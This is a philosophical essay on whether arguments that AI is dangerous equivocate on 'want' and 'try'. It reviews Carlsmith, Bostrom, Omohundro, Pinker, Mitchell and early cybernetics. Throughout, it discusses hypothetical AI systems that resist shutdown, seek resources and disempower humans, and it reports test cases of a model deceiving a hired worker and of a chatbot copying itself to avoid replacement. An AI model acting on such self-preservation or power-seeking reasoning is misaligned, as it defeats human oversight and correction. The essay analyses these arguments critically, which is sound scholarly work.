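# The charge that AI danger arguments equivocate on the word "want"

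## What is the charge of equivocation, and which argument is it aimed at?

Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous include the claim that an AI system will want things, try to get them, or pursue goals. Critics, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, reply that these words apply to machines only in a thin or figurative sense, while the alarming conclusions follow only if the words are meant in the fuller sense that applies to people.

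Logicians call this fault equivocation. If the critics are right, the reasoning is flawed, and evidence that AI systems are growing more capable would not fix it.

### Equivocation and how to test for it

Equivocation is a fault in an argument whose premises are each acceptable only if a shared word changes meaning between them. A stock example is the argument that a feather is light, what is light cannot be dark, and so a feather cannot be dark. The first premise is about weight and the second about colour. A crow's feather, which is black and weighs almost nothing, makes the second premise false if "light" refers to weight throughout, and the first false if it refers to colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a subtler example, which concludes that death is happiness from the premises that life has death as its end and that its end is happiness. Repeating "end"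 hides its change in meaning, from stopping in the first premise to purpose in the second.

A charge of equivocation has to meet three conditions:

- The word has two senses.
- Each premise containing the word is true on one of those senses only.
- No single sense makes all the premises true together.

The first condition is easy to meet, because nearly every common word has several senses. For example, someone might argue that a feather is light, light things are easy to lift, and so a feather is easy to lift. "Light" is ambiguous here, but the weight sense makes both premises true, and the argument works. The third condition also leaves room for a defender to propose a sense the critic had not considered. So a critic who shows only that "want" is ambiguous has not yet shown that the argument equivocates.

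Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, apply the full test to a related word, "intelligence". They reduce the case for existential risk (here, the risk that AI leads to human extinction) to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that the first premise is true of general intelligence, the human kind, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The second, they argue, is true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end.

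Müller and Cannon then try each sense of "intelligence" in both premises. A generally intelligent system could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people sometimes do, so the second premise loses its support. A purely instrumental system, such as a program that plays superhuman Go, optimises within the frame of its game, and they find no good account of how it would threaten anyone outside that frame. They therefore accept both premises, each in its own sense, but reject the argument. They add that their objection is not just that the terms are undefined. Someone who doubts their verdict on "intelligence" could still apply the same procedure to "want".

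Two other faults are easy to confuse with equivocation. One is a plain false premise. Someone who doubts that AI systems will ever have goals that last from one task to the next is disputing a matter of fact, and can happily grant that "goal" means the same thing on every line. Evidence about AI systems would settle that dispute. (If a speaker simply assumes the disputed point, that is begging the question, and the inference may still be valid. The encyclopedia's example is a speaker who calls capital punishment murder, and concludes that it is wrong, in front of people who disagree about whether it is murder.)

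The other is a word with one meaning but misleading associations. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), used "drives" for tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless designers explicitly counteract them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to the word in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), because it suggests a felt tug that willpower can sometimes resist. He added that people wouldn't normally speak of a human drive to fill out a tax return, although filing one serves many human ends. Omohundro's definition doesn't include such a tug, so a more neutral word would fix the problem. Changing the wording can't rescue an argument that equivocates, because the argument fails once the ambiguous word is replaced with a separate, exact word for each of its two meanings.

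Complaints about "want" are often mixed with complaints about motte-and-bailey, the practice of making a bold claim and retreating, when challenged, to a modest one that is easier to defend. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel, who coined the term, named it after a type of medieval castle with a pleasant enclosed yard (the bailey) and a dank but defensible tower (the motte). In a 2014 post for Oxford's Uehiro Centre, Shackel insisted that a motte-and-bailey is strictly neither a fallacy nor an equivocation, because it belongs to a doctrine, a whole body of propositions, while a fallacy belongs to a single argument. Suppose one person writes that AI will crave power, and another writes that AI will act as if it had goals. Their two sentences do not make up one fallacious argument, and testing for equivocation requires a single argument written down. Shackel would still allow criticism of people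 who profess the whole doctrine and use whichever half suits the moment.

### The argument in five steps

The danger argument has many versions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which challenges one part of the argument, describes its core as the claim that artificial agents with a wide variety of goals "will be motivated to seek power" and will disempower humanity in doing so. The paper treats the six premises in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) as a leading formulation. Some of these premises concern whether people will be able to build such systems by 2070 and whether they will have strong reasons to. Carlsmith first put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, then raised it to more than 10 percent in 2022.

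With dates and incentives left out, the part about what the systems would do has five steps. Italics mark the verbs in dispute.

1. Capable AI systems will have goals that they *pursue* across many situations.
2. Training does not reliably fix which goals these are.
3. Staying in operation and gaining resources serve most goals.
4. So such a system will *try* to stay in operation and gain resources, even against human attempts to stop it.
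5. A capable enough system will succeed.

"Want" is not on the list, but proponents use it as soon as they explain the first step. *Learning to Want*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens with the claim that building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things. It adds that the AI may or may not have human-style desires or feelings, but "will behave as though it wants things", steering reliably toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. Carlsmith instead makes the first step true by definition. He considers systems that make and carry out plans "in pursuit of objectives", using models of the world that represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power. Whether anyone will build such systems is then a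 separate premise.

The second step relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Final goals are those an agent pursues for their own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A very intelligent system's only final goal could therefore be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

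The thesis supports the second step less directly than it may seem. It counters the reassuring idea that a clever enough system would arrive at decent goals by itself. But it only concerns what is possible, and as Bostrom points out, it leaves open how hard it would be in practice to give a system a particular goal. The argument therefore also needs a claim about how people actually build AI. Carlsmith's third premise is that it will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, whatever input they met, than to build systems that would but still look attractive enough to deploy.

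The second step as worded above contains none of the disputed verbs, but Bostrom's own wording is looser. He begins the paper by warning against reading human motives into machines, and gives the example of a driver who complains that the car "really didn't want to start this morning". A few pages later, though, he considers a system so alien that it has no clear functional counterpart of human beliefs and desires, and still describes it as "motivated to pursue any given final goal".

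The third step is the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that the same means serve many different goals. One such means is self-preservation. If an agent has a goal that extends into the future, it is often more likely to achieve that goal if it still exists to work on it, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to acquire matter, energy and computing power, because these help with almost any project. Bostrom adds that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later.

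This thesis also has exceptions. Acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that can't easily get them or can't easily use them, and Omohundro sets aside a few "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off.

Bostrom's formulation of the thesis has two halves, the first "implying" the second. The first is that certain means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals and situations. This is a claim about cause and effect, and one could check it without settling anything about minds. The second is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those means. The numbered list puts the first half in step 3 and the second in step 4 to separate the claim about means from the disputed verb.

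The fourth step uses many mental words. Omohundro's standard illustration, developed in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a chess robot whose utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so futures in which that happens score very low, and a system that maximises its expected score will adopt the subgoal of preventing them. If it also predicts that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it "will be motivated" to stop the roboticist permanently, since its utility function doesn't penalise murder. For the same reason, it will break into computers for processing power and rob banks for money to spend on chess books and tutors. It would even resist having its utility function changed to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.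 Some form of "motivated to" appears under every heading of the essay, along with "want", "try" and "prefer".

Three years later, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reduced the argument to a conditional addressed to "you": if your goal is to play good chess, and you play none when switched off, then you "should try" to prevent the switching off. This is advice about what would make sense for anyone with that goal, whereas the 2013 essay is a forecast of what a machine will do. Omohundro reports that some people had dismissed the idea as "anthropomorphizing", and answers that it applies to any system "which is trying to accomplish something", including companies, insect hives and bacteria. Few people think that a company or a bacterium longs for anything, so Omohundro evidently uses "trying" in a wide sense.

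Carlsmith's use of "trying" shows why critics concentrate on such words. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, Carlsmith writes, "but it isn't trying to not get cleaned up, or trying to spread". The damage from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown, however large, is also passive, whereas power-seeking AI systems would be trying, in sophisticated ways, to undermine human efforts to stop them. For Carlsmith, this distinguishes the worry about power-seeking from ordinary worries about malfunctioning technology. An AI system that did not seek power might do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allowed, and it would not try to keep that power when people intervened. If AI systems weren't trying to gain or keep power, Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem in time.

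The fifth step contains no mental verb, though "succeed" presupposes an attempt. It depends mostly on whether a system that outperforms the best humans at tasks such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion would be able to defeat the people trying to contain it. Carlsmith treats this as a separate premise, that some of the power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.

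Step 4 is therefore both the conclusion of the first three steps and a premise for the fifth, so "try" has to mean the same thing in both roles. Critics suspect that proponents reach step 4 using a modest sense of the word, something like the steering described in *Learning to Want*, and then move to step 5 using the sense in which a person fights for their life. To meet all three conditions, a critic would have to say what the second sense adds to the first, find a step that is true only with that addition, and show that the argument from step 1 to step 5 does not work with steering alone or any other single sense.

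## What do Pinker, Mitchell and earlier critics object to?

People objected to talk of machines with wills of their own long before machines could hold a conversation. A 1960 exchange in the journal *Science* centered on programs that played checkers, and later critics have repeated much of it.

### Wiener's learning machines and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular assumption that only what people put into a machine can come out of it, so that people can always step in and change what it does. His counterexample was a checkers program that learns. A simple game-playing program gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces,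 and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program stops from time to time to review the record of past games and work out which weights would have correlated best with winning. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, such programs could beat the people who wrote them. He concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

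Wiener had two dangers in mind, though he did not separate them. One comes from people giving a machine a badly specified purpose, and it doesn't require the machine to have a will. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner by making bottles he couldn't sell, and a machine that learned from war games with the wrong rules for victory could win on points but sacrifice the nation's survival. Such machines work faster than people can follow, so their owners might find out too late when to switch them off. Wiener had made a similar point in a 1949 essay for the *New York Times*, which the paper never ran. He wrote that machines will do what people ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do". Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes this line from the archived draft.

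Wiener described the other danger by comparing machines to slaves. He argued that owners wish a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated their Roman masters. Unlike the bottle factory, however, a slave has wants of his own before the master gives any order, and Wiener did not explain how a machine would acquire such wants.

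Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had pioneered learning programs for checkers, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives extracts from his reply. A machine "is not a genie", Samuel wrote. He argued that it has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. The intentions it seems to show are either those the programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions derived from these", following rules the programmer also specified. He added that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

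This flatly denies the premise of the slavery comparison, but it doesn't answer the bottle factory example, since Wiener had already said that people gave the factory its purpose. Samuel also seems not to have noticed how much he conceded by allowing for subsidiary intentions. Omohundro's chess robot gets one purpose from its designers, to win at chess, and its resistance to being unplugged is a subsidiary intention derived from that purpose. Samuel could then rely only on the programmer, who would have written the rules for deriving one intention from another and would presumably know what they allowed.

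Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a report for *Fortune*, writes that Samuel expected programs to modify their own rules, modify the way they modified them, and even design more powerful machines. Samuel argued that none of this would give a machine a will, "properly defined", because people would first have to show it how to proceed, which would require understanding the matter better than it did. He acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night.

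Engineers at the time were already experimenting with machines like Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, which strengthened its own connections after successful responses. Today's neural networks descend from that work. Their designers specify a training procedure, which sets billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. This removes Samuel's reason for thinking that people would always understand what they had put into their machines, though it doesn't show that the networks have wills.

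Samuel never changed his mind. In Samuel (1981), he commented on a 1952 paper in which Wiener wrote that the dangers of machines were not those of "an independent will" but those of human stupidity in material form. Samuel observed that Wiener had based this on the belief that computers would remain far less complex than brains, and that the gap had since narrowed a good deal, but he declared the conclusion "still valid". He called Wiener's later fears an "almost paranoid obsession".

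Samuel took comfort in the thinness of machine motives, but the psychologist Ulric Neisser, whom Burck also quotes, thought it was a hazard. Neisser pointed out that human activity serves many motives at once, whereas a computer attends only to the problem it has. Because machine intelligence is "shallowly motivated", he argued, people should hesitate to let it make social, military or moral decisions. If machines really thought as people do, he added, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. Showing that machines want things only in a thin sense therefore does not establish that they are safe.

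Wiener blamed a different word, "machine". In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said it had "bamboozled" some people, who as a result did not realise what machines could and could not do.

### Pinker on intelligence and motivation

Steven Pinker argues that people who fear AI will subjugate humanity confuse intelligence with motivation. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal itself has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He makes this objection in almost the same words in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science adaptation from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and in a chapter for *Possible Minds* (2019).

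Pinker argues that human reasoning comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because it evolved by natural selection, a competitive process. A system that people designed could just as easily think like the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans to eat. He writes that expecting a superintelligent machine to enslave its makers makes about as much sense as worrying that jet planes, having surpassed eagles, will someday swoop down and seize our cattle.

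Pinker makes this objection while coming close to accepting that machines can really want things. His *Possible Minds* chapter, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, opens by praising AI as proof that knowledge, reason and purpose need no soul and no miraculous nerve tissue. He explains purpose as a matter of control, in which a system acts to change the world, guided by the gap between the way things are and a goal state. He credits Wiener with this idea and says that brains are only the most familiar systems that work this way.

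On Pinker's definition, a controller that keeps the water behind a dam at a set level has a purpose in the same sense as the engineer who installed it. The controller measures the level, compares it with the target, and opens or closes gates until the two match. (The dam is one of Pinker's own examples, though he uses it to make a different point.) He also has no separate, richer category for wanting. When he lists the pairs that alarmists confuse, he puts desires and goals on the same side as "the control elucidated by Wiener", and beliefs and inferences on the other. His account therefore gives little support to anyone who thinks that machines have goals only by metaphor.

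Pinker objects to the particular goals that people imagine AI having, and on this point proponents of the danger argument can accept nearly everything he says. His claim that goals are "extraneous" to intelligence is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which proponents use to argue that a clever system need not be kind and Pinker uses to argue that it need not be cruel. Both inferences are good, but neither is enough to predict what a given system will do.

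Pinker also asks why superintelligent robots would want to take over the world. Proponents answer with instrumental convergence, which gives a system reason to seek resources even if it lacks a primate's taste for dominance. Pinker's account of intelligence makes this answer harder to dismiss. If intelligence is skill at finding novel means to goals, and control over one's surroundings is a means to many goals, then a very intelligent system will be good at finding ways to gain that control.

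In a December 2023 Quillette interview, *There’s Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History*, Pinker said that an intelligent system will pursue whatever goals people program into it, and that keeping itself in power or even alive "need not be among them". That is true of the goals people give it, but instrumental convergence is about the goals that follow from those, Samuel's subsidiary intentions. None of these three texts by Pinker addresses the argument that such goals follow.

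Pinker's remarks on international relations in the same interview could be developed into a reply. He criticises Realism, the theory that states seek power and expansion because attacking first is their only defence against invasion. This is in effect an instrumental convergence argument about countries. Pinker objects that countries can protect themselves in other ways, as Switzerland does, and that many are content to stay within their borders and get rich through trade. He says Germany could probably conquer Austria, but asks "why would it want to?"

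Applied to machines, the thought would be that power may help with a goal without being worth seizing, since cooperation often gets the same result with less effort. Bostrom already allows such exceptions. Pinker doesn't apply the thought to machines himself, and the argument would need work, because Germany has neighbours who could make conquest difficult, while the last step of the danger argument assumes a system that can defeat everyone trying to contain it. Still, it is a serious objection to the move from "power is useful" to "the system will seek power", and it doesn't depend on what "want" means.

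### Are literal-minded machines self-refuting?

Pinker also discusses a second kind of danger story, in which machines do harm by accident while pursuing a goal people gave them. A dam controller floods a town because nobody instructed it to protect the people there. A system told to make paper clips turns everything in reach into paper clips, including human bodies, and another, told to maximise happiness, puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Pinker calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require a machine intelligent enough to rewire brains but so stupid that it wreaks havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

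The point about people is a prediction, and Pinker supports it with the history of safety. Rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. By his own account, though, governments and engineers achieved this by using accident statistics, which means they learned from accidents that had already happened. That works only if people survive the first serious accident with enough control left to change the design, and Wiener worried that machines' speed might prevent this.

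Pinker's point about machines depends on what he includes in intelligence. Choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, he says, "is intelligence", not an add-on that engineers might forget to install. He also counts the ability to work out what a speaker means in context as intelligence. In the Popular Science version, he jokes that a robot told to grab the waiter would lift the maître d' over its head only in a television comedy like *Get Smart*.

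But even if the dam controller is clever enough to know that the engineers would not have wanted the town flooded, that knowledge is, in Pinker's own terms, a belief. Whether the controller acts on it depends on its goals, which Pinker has just argued are extraneous to intelligence. If intelligence guarantees that a system acts on what people meant, then intelligence does include a goal. Pinker seems to use a narrow sense of "intelligence" against the first kind of story and a broader one against the second. Müller and Cannon accuse proponents of much the same shift between senses.

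His point is stronger for systems that get their goals through language. When a person types a request, such a system has to interpret it before it has any goal to pursue. Better interpretation then does produce a better goal, and the robot that lifts the maître d' is bad at its job. How reassuring this is depends on whether the request controls the system's behaviour or training has left behind some other target that the request doesn't affect. Only evidence about particular systems can settle that.

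By 2023 Pinker had shifted his position somewhat. In the Quillette interview he explains that in deep learning, engineers give a neural network a goal, measure the gap between the goal state and the network's current state, and send corrections back through its layers to shrink the gap. He calls the result "utterly opaque" because the means by which the network reaches its goal are spread across billions of connection weights. This opacity, he says, is the source of the worry about unforeseen and harmful solutions.

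Pinker would call such a system "artificially stupid", because he thinks intelligence consists of satisfying many goals at once, as Neisser observed of people. But he grants that a single network trained on a single goal might well be stupid in this way, and that deep learning builds such networks. He would prefer hybrid systems, with explicit goals and constraints that people could inspect and correct.

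This is a bigger concession than he makes it sound, because a scenario can hardly refute itself if the prevailing way of building AI might produce it. He can still doubt, as he did in the earlier texts, that such a system could win. Pinker had written that without human cooperation a power-seeking machine would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". In 2023 he argued that no system could outsmart eight billion people by reasoning from first principles, because knowledge takes experiments and experiments take time. His 2018 description of every AI system as an idiot savant is out of date, and he conceded in the interview that language models had achieved a competence with language that he would have guessed unlikely.

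### Wishful mnemonics

Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, starts with vocabulary, so her work seems a more likely place to find a complaint about the word "want". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI progress. The third is the lure of "wishful mnemonics", a term that the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined in 1976.

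Programmers give pieces of a program names, or mnemonics, to remind themselves what each piece is for. McDermott complained that AI researchers used mnemonics like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, although a computer runs the code in the same way whatever the name. He argued that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "until proven innocent" begging the question, and may mislead a lot of people, most of all himself. He advised calling the loop G0034 instead, and then seeing whether anyone could still believe that it carried out some part of understanding. Ireson-Paine notes in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a summary with the same title as McDermott's paper, that McDermott admitted to the mistakes he was ridiculing.

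McDermott's renaming works just as well on GOAL. Suppose a researcher relabels that part of a program G0034, then shows that the program compares the present situation with whatever G0034 contains and picks actions that reduce the difference. The researcher has then shown, without relying on the name, that G0034 works as a goal in Pinker's sense. If the researcher can show nothing of the kind, the name was the only evidence. McDermott asked for a demonstration and left open how it would turn out. He criticized researchers for begging the question, which they could do even while using a word in only one sense.

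Mitchell finds the habit everywhere in modern AI. A senior IBM executive said that the company's Watson program could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, said of its Go program that "AlphaGo's goal is to beat the best human players not just mimic them". David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, said after one match that it was only towards the end that "AlphaGo thought it would win". The names of tests encourage the habit too. When a program beats people on a "reading comprehension" dataset, headlines say that computers read better than humans, although the dataset tests only a very limited version of the skill.

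Mitchell anticipates the defence that such words are shorthand and that DeepMind's scientists know AlphaGo has no goals or thoughts "in the way humans do". She answers that the shorthand can still mislead the public and the press, and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems.

The AlphaGo remarks do fairly well on McDermott's test. The program estimates its chance of winning as a game goes on, so Silver's "thought it would win" corresponded to a number the program had computed. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves of human players and then trained it to win games against itself, which is roughly the difference between mimicking and beating that Hassabis had in mind. Mitchell is right to worry about a listener who takes "goal" to mean that AlphaGo hoped for victory, but a listener who takes it to mean that the program selects moves because they lead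 to wins would be correct.

The linguist Emily Bender and Nanna Inie have since taken up McDermott's phrase in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, published in Tech Policy Press. They argue for more accurate wording in science, journalism and everyday speech, even if it feels awkward at first. They worry about harm to users, especially vulnerable ones, who take a chatbot for something it isn't. Someone could accept their case and adopt their wording while still believing the danger argument.

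Mitchell criticizes Bostrom under a different fallacy, her fourth, which is the belief that intelligence resides entirely in the brain and could exist apart from a body. She quotes the orthogonality thesis and its paper-clip example, along with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's story of a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide levels by reducing the human population to zero. She thinks both men imagine a machine that is superintelligent yet lacks basic common sense. She argues that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that pure rationality could exist apart from the emotions and cultural biases that shape human thinking and objectives. Research on embodied cognition suggests to her that human intelligence is tightly integrated with emotions, desires, common sense and a strong sense of self, and she says it is not at all clear that anyone could separate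 them.

Mitchell and Pinker disagree on the main point, whether intelligence can be separated from goals. Pinker says it can, and that the two occur together in humans only because of evolution. Mitchell doubts it. If Pinker is right, one of her reasons for rejecting the paper-clip machine fails, but he can't assume that engineers could build great intelligence without the troublesome motives if she is right.

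Mitchell's view helps the danger argument as much as it hurts it. If general intelligence requires desires and a sense of self, then any machine that achieved it would want things in the full human sense, and critics could not object that "want" was figurative. Such a machine would presumably also have the common sense not to make paper clips at any cost, but some humans seek power despite having common sense.

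### The fear of desire

Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* is the most direct recent statement that the whole issue depends on wanting. It says "It's not intelligence we fear, but desire", and that a machine that knows a lot scares nobody until it wants something. The quoted words are the journalist's own, although Mitchell is one of the essay's main sources. The questions that follow move quickly from whether a machine can want things to whether it can crave power, thirst for resources or acquire a will to survive, though a person could answer yes to the first and no to the rest.

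The essay mainly disputes two stories about tests of AI systems. The historian Yuval Noah Harari said on television that OpenAI's model GPT-4 had hired a human online to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out, and had claimed to have a vision impairment. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a London lecture audience about a chatbot that had apparently copied itself to another server to avoid replacement, and said that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". The essay replies that researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone and given it a false name, and had told the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs. Like Samuel, it attributes the apparent intentions to the people who wrote the instructions. It concludes that today's systems show no evidence of goals or desires of their own, and that there is no reason to fear that they will develop a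 will to live, "unless, of course, we tell them to". That exception could cover many cases, because so many people write instructions for AI systems.

When she asked Hinton whether Anthropic's model Claude had a survival instinct, he appealed to instrumental convergence. He said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it, and so will derive the goal of surviving even if nobody supplies it. Mitchell called this a very old argument and rejected its account of how intelligent agents behave, because people who go to fetch coffee don't first try to secure the world's resources. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo went further and argued that a system could care about its survival only if it had something like a living body to maintain.

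Quanta Magazine also reports Mitchell's view that people believe machines have an instinct for self-preservation because chatbots use language so well. She compares chatbots with Sora, an AI system that generates videos. Nobody who asks Sora for a video imagines it worrying about avoiding being switched off or gathering all the resources it needs. People don't think of Sora as "a conscious, thinking entity", she says, because it doesn't communicate with them in language.

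Mitchell's comparison is a persuasive explanation of the public's reaction but weaker evidence about machines, because Sora differs from the systems that worry people in two ways. It doesn't talk, and it doesn't carry out a plan over many steps in surroundings that might interfere with it. It turns a request into a video and stops. Proponents of the danger arguments would not expect Sora to protect itself either, for reasons unrelated to language. A fairer comparison would be a system that plans but doesn't talk, such as Omohundro's example of a chess robot that blocks attempts to unplug it, which would be alarming even if it never produced a sentence. Mitchell's comparison is also about whether people think a system is conscious, but denying that the robot is conscious would not make it any easier to unplug. She grants elsewhere in the essay that a system with access to someone's bank account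 could do catastrophic harm while merely playing a role.

### Which of these complaints is equivocation?

Most of these critics dispute a premise. Samuel denied that a machine could form an intention its programmer had not provided for, which challenges step 4 of the argument. Pinker's confidence in testing and his brain-in-a-vat example challenge step 5. Mitchell doubts that intelligence can be separated from common sense, which challenges the orthogonality thesis behind step 2, and the Quanta essay's assessment of present systems challenges step 1. Any of these critics could be right even if "want" keeps a single meaning throughout the argument. The complaints about wishful mnemonics, and about chatbots that seem alive because they talk, concern misleading labels and could be resolved with better ones.

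Pinker's charge that people confuse intelligence with motivation sounds the most like a charge of equivocation. The reasoning he attacks is that humans are more intelligent than other animals and have dominated them, AI will be more intelligent than humans, and so AI will dominate humans. No word in this reasoning changes its meaning. If the reasoning fails, it fails because it generalises from one evolved species to machines that people design. Pinker also defines purpose in a way that covers both people and machines. This gives defenders of the five-step argument a single sense of the disputed verbs that might make every premise true, and a charge of equivocation succeeds only if there is no such sense. He doesn't ask whether his sense is strong enough to support the argument as far as step 4.

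Mitchell comes closer to the charge of equivocation. She distinguishes two senses of a word with phrases such as "in the human sense of *learn*" and "in the way humans do", and her remark that shorthand can shape experts' thinking describes how someone might switch between the senses without noticing. But her examples are about how capable AI systems are, and her paper is about overconfident forecasts. She doubts that the machine Bostrom and Russell describe could exist, but she does not accuse them of misusing "goal" or "objective". She never identifies a premise of the danger argument that is true in only one sense of a word.

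The clearest shift of meaning in these texts comes from a proponent, Hinton. According to Quanta Magazine, he concluded from the chatbot's behaviour that such systems "want to survive like we do". When the essay's author questioned him, he defended a different claim, that a system would work out that it needs to survive to finish its assigned task. People generally do not want to stay alive for that reason. Hinton's argument supports survival as a means, while "like we do" suggests survival for its own sake, along with a fear of death. Anyone who accepted the lecture's conclusion because of that defence would have been misled by the word "want". To bring the same charge against the five-step argument, a critic would still have to show that it depends on the words "like we do".

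## What can it mean to say that a machine wants something?

Pinker's definition of purpose as control is far from the full human sense of wanting that Mitchell has in mind. "Want" has at least three other senses between these two, and a charge of equivocation has to address all of them. For each sense, an observer could check, or at least try to check, whether it applies to a system. A thermostat, a homing missile, a chess engine and a language model inside a scaffold make good test cases.

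A scaffold is ordinary software that feeds a language model tasks, tools and results so that the model can act over many steps. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) calls this software a harness. The harness writes the prompts, processes the answers, calls outside tools and tracks the state of the task, in a loop that runs without human intervention.

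### Feedback control

The least demanding useful sense of "want" comes from wartime engineering. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then tried to define purpose using only an object's observable inputs and outputs.

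In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defined purposeful behaviour in stages. Behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. It is active if the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. They were most interested in purposeful behaviour that uses negative feedback, in which the gap between the object's present state and the goal controls what the object does next, so that each correction shrinks the gap.

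"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) counts a machine's behavior as purposeful only if it is directed toward a final condition, which rules out many machines. People build clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement isn't directed toward any final condition, and a roulette wheel is designed to be aimless. A torpedo that seeks its target does have a purpose of its own. The paper applies the same analysis to people. A machine with badly damped feedback overshoots its target, overcorrects and swings wider each time, and a patient with damage to the cerebellum spills a glass of water in much the same way. The paper suggests that the cerebellum's main function is to control such feedback.

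The test for feedback control is whether a system corrects itself when it is pushed off course in several ways. A thermostat passes because the heater runs longer if someone opens a window in January. *The Road to Wanting*, another part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a simple thermostat in which a two-metal strip bends with the temperature and switches on the heater at 70°F or the air conditioner at 74°F. A rock rolling downhill fails the test because it stops in the first ravine it reaches.

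A missile that homes in on an aircraft works like the target-seeking torpedo in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943). If it steers towards where the aircraft is now, it resembles the paper's amoeba following a stimulus, and if it steers towards where the aircraft will be, it resembles the paper's cat chasing a mouse. A chess engine also corrects its course using feedback, if one counts the opponent's moves as the disturbance. A bare language model answering one question is closer to the paper's example of a snake striking too fast to adjust to the frog's movements, because the model gets no feedback from the world while it writes. Inside a scaffold, the model can get feedback by writing a program, seeing which tests fail and rewriting it. Soares's "behaviourist" sense of wanting requires the same kind of correction across a much wider range of obstacles.

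The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that the 1943 definition admits too much. He pointed out that if behaviour is any change with respect to surroundings, a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. The definition of purpose was just as broad. If someone adds a weight to a roulette wheel, or a clock happens to break down at midnight on the first of January, the device reaches a final condition in definite correlation with another object or event, and so counts as having a purpose.

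In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their earlier paper. They conceded that purposeful behaviour can be passive, as in the movement of a compass needle or of the weighted wheel. But they still insisted that people should be able to recognise a purpose from the act, without studying the structure of the thing that acts.

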